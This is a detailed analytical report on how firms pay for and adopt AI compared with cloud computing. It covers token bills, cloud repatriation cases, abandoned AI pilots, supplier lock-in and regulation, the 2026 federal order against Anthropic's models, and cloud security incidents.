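Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and capital spending. They think this is because most companies rent AI and record the fees as operating expenses. AI bills therefore resemble cloud bills. Providers charge for language models by the token, many people in a firm can add to the bill, and the person who signs the contract can't easily predict the total.

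Chatterji and colleagues found that output at organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 roughly quadrupled by March 2026. Growth sped up in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time, so it wasn't just recent buyers settling in. A customer that budgeted from its own past use would not have anticipated this increase. Most of the output came from ordinary chat rather than OpenAI's coding agent, which can use many tokens on one task.

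A bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of each, so falling prices could in principle cancel out the growth in use. If use quadruples in nine months, the price per token must fall by 75% over the same period to keep the bill level, a rate of about 84% a year. Amazon's basic storage service took more than ten years to become that much cheaper, and customers' total spending on AWS kept rising during that time because they used far more and new customers kept arriving.

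Prices for language models have fallen much faster than that, but a firm can still spend more if it moves to a newer, more expensive model or gives its agents longer tasks. Chatterji and colleagues measured tokens, not what customers paid, so their figures don't show how bills changed.

Surveys suggest that many firms' bills rose anyway. Cloudera, which sells software for running data and AI systems across clouds and companies' own machines, commissioned a survey from Wakefield Research in September 2026. *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* (Tredger, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers, including 525 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In that region, 85% had limited or redesigned uses of AI because of rising token consumption.

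"Limited or redesigned" could include something as mild as sending simple questions to a cheaper model. Only 45% named the cost of tokens and of running models as a barrier, against 75% who named governance, so many of the 85% were probably doing routine cost control. Gibson (2026), in *Enterprises forced to redesign AI projects due to token costs*, reports that a smaller group, 25%, had paused or cancelled projects because of unpredictable costs. Cloudera benefits from such findings because it sells a way to move AI work to wherever it is cheapest.

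In the same survey, 23% of firms in the region said AI earned more than it cost, and 57% said it broke even. A firm that only breaks even would struggle to absorb a doubled bill. These figures are shares of firms, not amounts of money, so they don't show whether AI bills have extreme cases like those of IT projects.

Firms hired FinOps specialists to track and control what they spend on cloud and other technology, and these specialists now manage AI spending too. In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), 98% of 1,192 respondents managed AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. Firms now have people who understand metered bills, which few had when they first moved to the cloud. But Flexera's respondents, many of whom presumably have such specialists too, still reported more waste when AI workloads arrived.

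On this evidence, falling prices have probably not offset rising use for most heavy users. Those firms haven't necessarily overspent, since a company that uses four times as many tokens has made a good investment if they are worth the money. An overrun is a bill above the forecast, and the best explanation for overruns in 2026 is that firms underestimated how much their staff would use AI.

### Which cloud costs are a guide to AI

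The distribution of IT overruns should also apply well to projects that connect AI agents to existing systems. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in extreme overruns between types of IT project, between small and large projects, or between government agencies and firms. Overruns also didn't shrink between 2002 and 2014, despite better tools. Agents are unlikely to be an exception, because the proposed cause of extreme overruns is dependency between systems, and a claims agent depends on many other systems.

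If AI does much of the connecting work, the cost will fall but the overrun may not, because planners who expect the savings will set smaller budgets. Employee assistants have few dependencies, so their main risk is the running cost.

The 29% estimate of cloud waste shouldn't be applied to AI. Much of the waste that Brand and colleagues measured comes from idle machines that firms still pay for, whereas a firm that pays for AI by the token pays nothing when nobody sends a request. AI has its own waste, such as licences that staff don't use and large models doing work that a small one could do, but this may not add up to the same percentage.

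It is hard to judge whether firms will take as long to learn AI as they took to learn cloud. The basic cloud product, a rented server, changed slowly enough for firms to master it in four years. AI models change every few months, and each change may set users back a little, as new types of machine did with cloud teams. But AI is easier to start using, which could shorten the first stage of learning.

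The most useful finding for a forecast is that new teams learned almost from scratch, because it concerns how organisations share knowledge rather than how servers work. Suppose an insurer's marketing department starts using AI in 2025 and its claims department starts in 2027. If AI follows cloud's pace, marketing will stop improving around 2029 and claims around 2031. A forecaster who counts four years from the insurer's first purchase would expect claims to stop improving around 2029, two years too early.

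## Moving back from the cloud and abandoning AI projects

A firm whose cloud bill keeps exceeding its budget can rent fewer cloud machines or move workloads back to on-premises or privately rented machines, a step the industry calls repatriation. Such reversals matter for forecasting because a diffusion curve normally assumes that firms keep a technology once they adopt it. If many cloud customers went back, or if the firms now dropping AI projects are also reversing their adoption, forecasts of AI adoption should be lower.

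### What counts as moving back

An insurer repatriates its claims system only if the system has been running in the cloud and the insurer moves it back to its own servers. If the insurer starts moving the system to Amazon's cloud but gives up halfway, and the system stays on its own servers, it has cancelled a migration. If it runs its website in the cloud and keeps its claims system in its own building, it has a hybrid setup. If it buys servers for a new fraud detector, it is placing new work on-premises.

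All of these choices can raise spending on private machines, so server sales are poor evidence of repatriation. S&P Global, which surveys data-centre customers, considers "repatriation" a loaded word because it can suggest a strategic retreat from the cloud when a firm is only correcting one bad deployment.

### Dropbox, 37signals and GEICO

Dropbox, a file-storage company, moved most of its users' data from outside providers, chiefly Amazon, to machines it had designed itself and kept in leased data-centre space. It finished the move in the last quarter of 2016, according to the *S-1* (2018) it filed before going public. That year it paid its outside provider $92.5 million less and spent $53.0 million more on its own equipment, space and support, a net saving of $39.5 million. In 2017, it cut its infrastructure costs by another $35.1 million.

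GeekWire, a technology news site, adds the two figures to get $74.6 million, the drop in yearly costs between 2015 and 2017. The total saved over the two years, measured against 2015, is about $114 million. Both totals are flawed because Dropbox stored data twice during the move, which made the starting costs unusually high, and closed long-inactive free accounts, which would have cut an Amazon bill too. But its paying users grew by 35% in 2016, so staying with Amazon would probably have cost more each year.

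Dropbox's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service, rose from 33% to 54% in 2016. If infrastructure costs had stayed level instead of falling, the margin would still have reached 49%, because revenue grew by 40%. In 2017, Dropbox kept more than 90% of user data on its own machines and used Amazon for the rest. It gives the same share in its annual report for 2025.

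37signals, a much smaller software company, moved seven applications out of AWS in 2023, including its email service HEY. Co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson (2024) reports in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years* that the company's yearly cloud bill fell from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. The new servers cost about $700,000, which the company recovered within 2023. It already rented data-centre racks with spare room, and it hired nobody for the move, according to 37signals' *We left the cloud*.

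The remaining $1.3 million was for file storage at Amazon, under a contract that ran until the summer of 2025. The company then moved those billions of files too, according to 37signals' *Moving Mountains of Data off S3*. Heinemeier Hansson put the replacement at about $1.5 million for hardware and slightly under $1 million for five years of support. Five years of Amazon storage would have cost $6.5 million, so the move saves money only if the hardware costs less than about $5.5 million. Just over a year later, the same system had a list price of $19 million, according to the commentator Vonng (2026). Buyers rarely pay list price, but a firm copying 37signals in 2026 could easily lose money.

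GEICO, a large American car insurer, is the most useful case for forecasting AI in big, old organisations. It decided in 2013 to move to the cloud and had 80% of its workloads there by 2020. *GEICO Shows the Way to Repatriation* (Jander, 2024) reports that by 2021 it was paying eight providers over $300 million a year, half of it to one provider. Rebecca Weekly, who runs GEICO's infrastructure, told the trade publication The Stack that bills had risen 2.5 times and reliability had worsened. HashiCorp's *How GEICO lowered its $300M cloud spend and decoupled security*, a supplier's account of a later GEICO talk, reports that costs tripled. Neither figure adjusts for growth in GEICO's computing.

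Weekly partly blames the decision to copy old programs to the cloud unchanged. GEICO put off modernising until after the move, as AWS advises, and then didn't get round to it. In 2023, ten years into the migration, it still had more than 600 old systems that barely communicated with each other.

GEICO plans to bring back at least half of its cloud workloads by 2029. According to The Stack, its engineers report that computing on its new machines costs 50% less per core and storage 60% less per gigabyte than on its remaining cloud services and the branded servers it used before. These per-unit savings don't show how much the whole programme saves after the cost of the rebuild. The engineers also warn that companies copying this approach will need to hire specialists, including people who write the low-level software that starts a server.

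All three companies store a lot of data and have fairly steady demand, which suits owned machines. Their cases are also well known because the companies talked about them publicly, and a firm that tried to leave the cloud and failed has little reason to do the same.

### Why surveys range from 5% to 97%

The most quoted repatriation figure comes from a survey of chief information officers by the bank Barclays. *Survey says* (Kinney, 2024) reports that the share planning to move workloads back to private infrastructure rose from 43% in late 2020 to 83% in 2024. It reached 86% at the end of that year, according to the software firm Azati. Other surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Node4, which hosts computing for other firms, surveyed 601 mid-market executives, and ITPro's *Enterprises are keen on cloud repatriation* reports its findings alongside those of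 the research firm IDC. Cloudian, which sells storage systems, commissioned a survey of 212 people that APMdigest published.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Node4 | Plan to move everything back within a year | 5% |
| IDC | Plan to move everything back | 8–9% |
| S&P Global, 2021 | Likely to move some workloads within a year (firms with their own or shared data centres) | About 50% |
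| Cloudian | Have moved some workloads in the past two years | 75% |
| Barclays, 2024 | Plan to move some workloads | 83% |
| Node4 | Plan to move at least a few workloads within a year | 97% |

Node4's survey produced both the lowest and the highest figure in the table. Both figures have the same respondents and sponsor, so the whole gap comes from whether "repatriation" means moving any workload or all of them. Channelnomics' *Breaking Down the 83% Public Cloud Repatriation Number* calls the Barclays figure both real and misleading for similar reasons, since a bank that moves one database out of a thousand back from the cloud gives the same answer as a bank that closes its cloud account.

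The difference between planning to move workloads back from the cloud and doing so matters less than it seems, since Cloudian found that 75% of respondents had already moved some. But that survey is small, and its sponsor profits when firms buy their own storage. S&P Global's 50% figure covers only firms that already had somewhere to put the workloads.

None of these surveys measures the share of computing that moved back from the cloud, which is what a forecaster needs. If 86% of firms each brought back 5% of their cloud workloads, total cloud workloads would fall by about 4%. AWS alone added roughly $27 billion in annual revenue during 2025. About ninety customers the size of GEICO would have to leave completely to cancel that growth, even if all of their spending had gone to AWS.

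Some of AWS's growth comes from AI, so its revenue could keep rising even if older kinds of work slowed. The same is true of worldwide spending on public cloud, which Azati puts above $700 billion. Eurostat's adoption rate was still rising in 2025, but it would count both Dropbox and GEICO as cloud users after their moves, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Together, the figures make it very unlikely that repatriation slowed the first adoption of cloud, but they leave open whether it has limited how much of their computing large firms eventually put there.

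### Does the cloud make software companies less valuable?

Wang and Casado (2021), in *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox*, argue that firms are slow to leave because they underestimate what staying costs them. Both work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They estimated that 50 large listed software companies spent $8 billion a year on cloud services, and assumed that running the same work themselves would cost half as much. Investors at the time valued these companies at 24 to 25 times their yearly gross profit, so the calculation is

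lost value = $8 billion × 0.5 × 25 = $100 billion

"The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox" estimates that cloud costs have cut the market value of a broad group of large companies by more than $500 billion. It argues that a new company would be foolish not to start in the cloud, but that a large one should consider bringing back its heaviest workloads. Of the companies interviewed, even those most determined to leave kept 10% to 30% or more of their workloads in the cloud.

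The result depends heavily on the assumed saving and multiple. With a saving of 25% and a multiple of 12, the loss is $24 billion. The multiple is the weaker assumption, because investors pay 25 times gross profit for companies they expect to grow quickly. A company that takes its best engineers off its product to build a data centre may grow more slowly and lose some of that multiple. CIO Africa's *The Wrong Way To Think About IT* makes a related objection, citing the analyst Corey Quinn's view that business customers always put releasing products quickly ahead of saving money.

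Scale is a more basic problem. A company with a $100 million cloud bill might save $50 million, enough to pay for a team of hardware specialists, but one with a $200,000 bill might save $100,000, probably less than one experienced infrastructure engineer costs in the United States. The threshold can be as low as a few million dollars, as it was for 37signals, but that company already had the racks and the staff. Heinemeier Hansson himself recommends the cloud for very young companies and those whose demand swings widely.

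Most firms are small, so they will never reach the size at which leaving the cloud saves money. The firms that do reach it account for a large share of spending, so the argument matters more for intensity of use than for the adoption rate.

### Abandoned AI pilots

People tend to lump together three kinds of AI reversal. A firm can abandon a pilot, bring back staff whose work it had given to AI, or replace a rented model with one it runs itself.

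The most alarming figures come from pilots. S&P Global's market research arm surveyed about 1,000 people at North American and European companies in 2025 and found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, small trials of whether an idea works. The 42% is a share of companies, so it includes a company that dropped both of its two trials but not one that dropped twenty of fifty. The figures are also self-reported, and "initiative" can mean anything from a weekend experiment to a company-wide system.

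The best-known figure is from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at MIT, which found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses collected at conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. For AI tools built for a particular task, it found that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production with a measurable effect. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded. Many more organisations, about 40%, had deployed general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

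NANDA also looked for returns over six months, which is short for a technology with a J-curve. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, which its report recommends as a remedy. Others repeat the number without these qualifications. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *95% of Enterprise AI Projects Fail. The 5% Do This*, a consultancy's marketing page, presents the finding as a failure rate for projects and offers a framework for avoiding failure.

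In November 2026, *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This is again a share of firms, which rises with the number of projects each firm tries. If each project has a 10% chance of being dropped, independently of the others, a firm with eight projects has a 57% chance of dropping at least one. Over half of firms could therefore have dropped a project even if nine in ten projects survived. According to *AI Rollback* (2026), a survey by the AI company CambrianEdge.ai found that a much lower share of organisations, 18%, had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives, and the reasons given were poor quality and adoption problems. Neither survey result is a failure rate for projects.

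A project can miss its target without being abandoned. *Large Enterprises Cut AI Spend After Majority Miss ROI Targets* (Blake, 2026) reports the research firm Forrester's finding that 75% of large companies' AI projects fall short of their promised returns. That group includes a project that promised a 50% return and earned 20%. Planners who overestimate benefits will miss targets even when the technology is good. Forrester also found companies that are still adopters but are moving money from company-wide language models to narrower uses, such as handling order tracking and returns, which cut calls to their call centres.

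Meanwhile, total spending rose. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimates that enterprise AI spending reached $176.8 billion by September 2026, 5.4 times the previous year's level (Blake, 2026, *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall*). The same article cites a forecast that firms will abandon over 40% of agent projects by 2027 because of unexpected running costs. S&P Global's respondents were already scrapping proofs of concept at about that rate.

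### Bringing back human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents.

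Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs, and let the staff stay.

Both companies reversed a staffing decision, but neither gave up AI. The cases are probably a better guide to critical operations than the pilot surveys, because the systems were already serving real customers when the problems appeared. They also show that a firm can overestimate how much a working system replaces. However, they don't provide a base rate, and such reversals may be rare, since only 2% of American firms in the Census supplement had cut jobs because of AI.

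### Running a model in-house

Cloudera, the software company behind the survey on token costs, reported in August 2026 that two-thirds of 1,500 respondents had moved AI workloads off public clouds to private or on-premises machines. Virtualization Review (2026) adds that 29% expected to spend more on cloud over the next two years. The survey covers where the AI runs, not who owns the model. A company can pay a supplier for each token, run a freely downloadable model on rented cloud servers, or run that model on its own machines. Moving a downloadable model from rented servers to the company's own machines is repatriation in the ordinary sense. A company that moves to its own machines after paying per token also gives up the supplier's model, and Cloudera's figure doesn't show how many firms did that.

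The cost comparison works the same way as it does for cloud. Suppose a supplier charges £2 per million tokens and a server with a suitable model costs £10,000 a month, including power and staff. The server is cheaper only if the company uses more than 5 billion tokens a month and the server can handle them. Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2025) compares the two options for language models, but Lenovo sells servers, and the analysis deliberately leaves out costs beyond core infrastructure, so it isn't a full budget.

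Cost isn't the only motive for moving back. In a survey by the network company GTT Communications, AI security and compliance seemed to matter more than cost in moves to private cloud, according to ITPro's *AI security and compliance concerns are driving a private cloud boom*. Another reason Weekly gave at GEICO was that cloud providers wanted payment up front for three years of AI capacity and took nine months to supply it, which removed much of the advantage of renting.

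Bringing a model in-house is the AI reversal that most resembles cloud repatriation. The company still uses AI, and may use more of it once each extra request costs almost nothing, so this kind of reversal should lower forecasts of AI suppliers' revenue but not forecasts of the adoption rate.

Abandoning an AI pilot differs from moving back from the cloud because the firm usually never depended on the pilot, whereas Dropbox and GEICO moved systems that had run in the cloud for years. The closest cloud equivalents are cancelled migrations and forgotten test servers. Nobody has a reliable count of either, so we can't use the cloud record to judge whether a 46% scrap rate is high. AI trials also cost little to start, which encourages firms to run many and keep few.

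Abandoned pilots are a weak reason to lower a forecast for assistants, because adoption of assistants kept rising through the years when these surveys appeared. Abandoned pilots matter more in forecasts for agents in core operations, where forecasters often have only announced projects to count. If the scrap rate S&P Global reported holds for agents, only about half of those projects will reach production.

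## Supplier lock-in

A firm unhappy with its cloud or AI supplier can change suppliers and keep the technology. Few cloud customers switch, which economists attribute mainly to switching costs.

### Why customers stay when a rival is cheaper

A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. Lock-in occurs when that cost keeps a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics, traces lock-in to incompatible products. A customer that can't carry over what it built for one supplier must rebuild it for the next.

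Suppose an insurer pays cloud provider A £100,000 a month, and provider B offers an equivalent service for £85,000. Moving would cost £600,000 in engineers' time, retraining and a few months of paying both providers. If the insurer plans three years ahead, it would save 36 × £15,000, or £540,000. That is less than the cost of moving, so it stays. In general a customer stays as long as

(current price − rival's price) × months in the plan < switching cost

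Provider A can therefore charge up to £600,000 / 36, or about £16,700 a month, more than B before the insurer leaves.

Providers know this before they sign a customer, so they compete hardest at the start. If the insurer will later pay up to £600,000 in extra charges, A can afford to offer it nearly that much in discounts or free credits to win the contract. If the discounts equalled the later charges, the insurer would lose nothing overall, ignoring interest. Farrell and Klemperer think this early competition can replace ordinary competition and is sometimes fiercer, but they conclude that incompatibility more often weakens competition and favours the established seller.

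### What ties a firm to its cloud provider

The best official evidence on cloud lock-in is *Cloud services market investigation*, the final decision that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in July 2025. It covers five ties to suppliers that forecasters often mention together, and the CMA considers some more harmful than others.

| Tie | How it works | The CMA's finding |
|---|---|---|
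| Data transfer ("egress") fees | The provider charges for data leaving its systems | A key barrier, worst for smaller customers and those storing a lot of data |
| Provider-specific services | A program written for one provider's database needs changes to run on another's | Customers can't easily compare, replace or combine services |
| Staff skills | Engineers know one provider's tools | A further reason not to move |
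| Committed-spend discounts | The customer promises a minimum spend for a lower price | Widespread, but rivals can profitably compete against them |
| Software licences | Some Microsoft programs cost more on rival clouds, or customers can't bring their licences there | Reduces competition |

Egress fees are probably a small part of most customers' switching costs. Amazon charges about 2 cents per gigabyte a month for storage, so for a customer that only stored files, a one-time fee of 5 cents per gigabyte to take the data out would equal about two and a half months' bills. The fees matter more to a firm that uses two clouds side by side, because it pays each time data crosses between them.

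A company that already runs Windows Server and Microsoft's SQL Server database on its own machines has a reason to choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The CMA found that Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more to license some of these products than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. So some cloud lock-in came from the technology that cloud replaced.

Less than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year, a rate at which fewer than one in ten would move in a decade. Low switching could reflect satisfaction as well as lock-in, and customers told the CMA that providers offered them quality and innovation. But many also thought that the costs of switching outweighed the benefits. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is hard to explain if customers could leave cheaply. The two companies each had 30–40% of the market for rented infrastructure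 in 2024, against 5–10% for Google.

Nobody knows how much lock-in costs customers. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year on spending of £10.5 billion. It chose the 5% as an illustration and did not estimate the real figure.

### What the British regulator has done since

The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud, which lets the regulator write conduct rules for a single company. The board took a softer approach. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, both companies volunteered to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also promised products that connect their data centres directly to each other and to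 Google's.

Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called this "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. His company competes with Amazon and Microsoft, but the regulator itself was only partly satisfied six months later. On 16 October it said that both companies could do more and that it might still open a full cloud investigation, as Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports. In November it began asking developers how they use access-control tools and Kubernetes, a system for running programs on different clouds, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

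The CMA treated Microsoft's licences more strictly because it had seen no material progress on them. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed strategic market status for it in October. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products, and the designation could lead to rules on bundles and compatibility (Salvador, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, 2026). The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

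### The European Union's switching rules

The EU's Data Act (full text on EUR-Lex) bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. Until then, a provider may charge only what the switch costs it. A customer can move to another provider or back to its own machines, and the provider can't require more than two months' notice. If the normal transition period is technically unfeasible, the provider may take up to seven months but must keep the service running. Even a difficult move should therefore end within about nine months of notice, unless the customer asks for longer.

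The right to leave also overrides a contract's minimum term, even in contracts signed before September 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But a provider can still charge an early termination penalty if it disclosed the penalty before the customer signed. A firm that leaves two years into a three-year commitment could therefore move its data out for free and still owe a large penalty. Firms also still pay ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between clouds they use in parallel, and the cost of their own migration work, according to *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026).

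The Act gives customers the least protection from the strongest forms of lock-in. A provider that rents out plain servers must help the customer get equivalent performance from its new supplier. A provider of databases or finished software has lighter duties, such as opening its interfaces and exporting the customer's data in a standard format. No provider has to hand over trade secrets or build new technology, and the ban on charges doesn't apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer.

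Suppose £50,000 of the insurer's £600,000 moving cost consists of charges that the Act abolishes. Moving now costs £550,000, still more than the £540,000 saving, so the insurer stays. But provider A can now charge only about £15,300 a month more than B without losing the insurer, down from £16,700. The insurer benefits from the Act without switching, as long as it knows its options when it renegotiates. Switching rates alone will therefore be a poor measure of whether the Act works.

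The rules could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets out the amendments line by line. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the package only in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

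### Changing an AI model

In principle, a language model is much easier to replace than a cloud provider. The main suppliers' APIs are similar, so a programmer may need to change only a few lines of code to switch. Customers have little data to move, because a model called through an API doesn't store their records as a database does. Many products also offer several suppliers' models in one interface, so an administrator can remove one without retraining staff.

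Testing a replacement model takes more work. Suppose an insurer has tuned its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, until the model handles 97% of 2,000 past claims correctly. A rival's model also scores 97%, but its 60 mistakes may be on different claims. The insurer's staff have learned where the old model goes wrong and check those cases by hand, so if the insurer switches, they must learn where the new one goes wrong. This hardly matters for an assistant that drafts emails, but for payments the relearning could take months.

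Agents tie a company more closely to its supplier. An insurer that builds a claims agent on one vendor's platform also uses that vendor's connections to other software, permission settings and activity logs. It may be able to swap the model in an afternoon but have to rebuild everything else to leave the platform. Stored context, such as past conversations, project files and notes on how a team works, is also hard to move to another product in a usable form.

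Suppliers can also loosen lock-in by retiring old models, because customers must then retest a replacement even if they stay. Suppose retesting costs £60,000 for a rival's model and £40,000 for the same supplier's next version. Leaving normally costs £60,000, but once the supplier announces that it will switch off the old model, staying costs £40,000, so leaving costs only £20,000 more. For a customer that plans a year ahead, the premium the supplier can charge falls from £5,000 a month to about £1,700. Cloud customers rarely get this opportunity, because providers tend to keep old services running for years.

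AI may also make the cloud itself easier to leave. Amazon and Microsoft are adopting common standards for connecting agents to their services, and the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". The CMA's caution is reasonable because the agents now on sale mostly help firms move into the cloud, which is what their makers want.

### How often firms change AI supplier

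There is not yet a reliable AI equivalent of the CMA's 1% switching figure. This is a serious gap for forecasters, because the arguments above support opposite conclusions and only a count of firms that switched suppliers could settle the question.

Market shares can't substitute for data on switching, because a supplier can lose most of its share without losing a customer. Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprise AI spending grew 5.4-fold in a year. In a market growing that fast, a supplier that began with half of all spending, kept every customer at the same level of spending and won no new ones would end the year with about 9%.

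Usage records from suppliers are only weak evidence of lock-in. Output roughly quadrupled among the existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers that Chatterji and colleagues followed, so any departures were small next to the growth in use. But a firm can quadruple its use of one supplier's model while signing up with another. Firms probably use several models at once more often than they replace one with another. The CMA found that cloud customers, especially large ones, were more likely to use several providers than to switch.

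The regulator also asked whether AI was making firms reconsider their cloud provider. In 2025 it found that AI played only a limited part in that choice, though it expected this to change. That evidence is more than a year old, and AI spending has since grown several times over.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government came close to running an experiment in forced switching. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had been in dispute with the AI company Anthropic since January over the use of its models for military purposes and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. His post, quoted by the radio station WFMD, gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase them out. Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a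 supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Some agencies dropped Anthropic within weeks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from USAi.gov, a government AI site, and from its main list of approved suppliers. Anthropic's head of public sector said in a March court declaration, reported by FedScoop, that six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using its technology, while ten more still had contracts or used it through third parties.

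Anthropic sued on 9 March, and courts soon issued conflicting rulings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, issued by Judge Rita Lin on 26 March, barred the agencies from enforcing the president's directive. GSA then reversed its removal and said it would offer Anthropic's models in its assistant, GSA Chat. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the government gave notice on 2 April that it would appeal. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate case, let the supply-chain designation stand until it had fully reviewed the matter, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

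Judge Lin reached her final ruling more than five months after the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government offered to justify its actions "slim". According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the government still won on one claim for several agencies, including Commerce, Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the record didn't establish that they had taken a final action. The judge refused the government's request to pause the ruling for seven days. The Washington case was still pending.

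The Department of War continued the replacement. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System, military software made by Palantir. The six months had run out at the end of August, so the department finished roughly on time.

GSA's reversal shows how easily an agency can remove a model from a shared menu and put it back. Replacing the models in Maven took about half a year, which is long for a model swap but short compared with GEICO's decade of cloud migration. That is probably near the fast end for a system like Maven, because the department was acting on an order, didn't have to show that the move saved money, and replaced only the models, not Maven itself. The department's statement establishes that it stopped using the old models, but not what the change cost or whether the new models do the job as well.

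The case also shows that a customer can lose a supplier overnight for reasons unrelated to price or quality, a risk the insurer's calculation leaves out. The obvious protection is to keep a second model tested and ready, which for the insurer would mean paying the £60,000 before it needs to. Firms that run critical operations are the most likely to do this, and banks already face questions about their dependence on a few cloud providers.

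### Whether lock-in changes the pace of adoption

British spending on cloud services almost tripled from 2020 to 2024, growing by nearly 30% a year, while fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Lock-in may have slowed this growth but didn't stop it, and its effect on first adoption can't have been large.

There are reasons to expect lock-in to have small effects on adoption in both directions. Suppliers who expect to lock customers in can offer early discounts and free credits, which make a new technology cheaper to try and can speed up first adoption. Fear of lock-in then slows further use. The Amazon customers who were avoiding its databases in 2016 still counted as adopters, but lock-in reduced how heavily they used its services.

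AI should follow the same pattern, so a general forecast of the adoption rate needs no adjustment for lock-in. But a forecast for agents in core operations should allow some extra time, perhaps months, for firms to test a second supplier or negotiate exit terms. Lock-in affects who profits more than it affects the pace of adoption. If models stay easy to swap, their makers will have to keep competing on price, and the lasting margins will go to whoever owns the platform that holds an agent's permissions and connections. For many British offices, that owner may well be Microsoft, which is one reason the CMA began with its business software.

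## Security breaches and outages

A firm that stays with one cloud supplier for years relies on it to prevent breaches and outages, but the supplier does only part of that work. The customer does the rest, under what cloud companies call the shared responsibility model.

### Who secures what

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides one physical server into many rented ones. The customer protects what it puts there, including its data, its staff's accounts and permissions, and settings such as firewall rules, which decide what traffic can reach a program. The division depends on the service. An insurer that rents a plain server must install security updates itself. If it rents a managed database, Amazon installs the updates, but the insurer still decides who can read the records.

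A breach is unauthorized access to data or systems, and an outage is a period when authorized users can't use them. Either can start with the customer or the cloud provider.

| Event | Type | Whose side failed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Breach | Customer | About 106 million people |
| Email hosted by Microsoft, 2023 | Breach | Provider | 22 organisations, over 500 people |
| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Breach | Mostly customers | Up to 165 organisations |
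| UniSuper on Google Cloud, 2024 | Outage | Provider | One pension fund with 647,000 members |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Outage | Provider | Most services in Amazon's most popular region |

The provider was at fault in three of these five events, but that is weak evidence of how often providers fail. These are famous cases, and a provider's failure is more likely to become famous because so many people notice it.

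### Capital One and Snowflake

Capital One, a large American bank, kept customer records on Amazon's cloud behind a misconfigured firewall. Between March and July 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied the records of 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians, according to MIT Technology Review's *A hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers*. The U.S. Attorney's Office reports in *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* that she searched Amazon's cloud for accounts with faulty settings and took data from more than 30 organisations.

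The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Capital One first expected the incident to cost $100 million to $150 million, mostly for credit monitoring and legal support. The bank later paid an $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million. The fine and settlement alone came to $270 million, or about $2.50 for each person affected. That total is nearly twice the top of the bank's estimate. The bank had insurance for up to $400 million.

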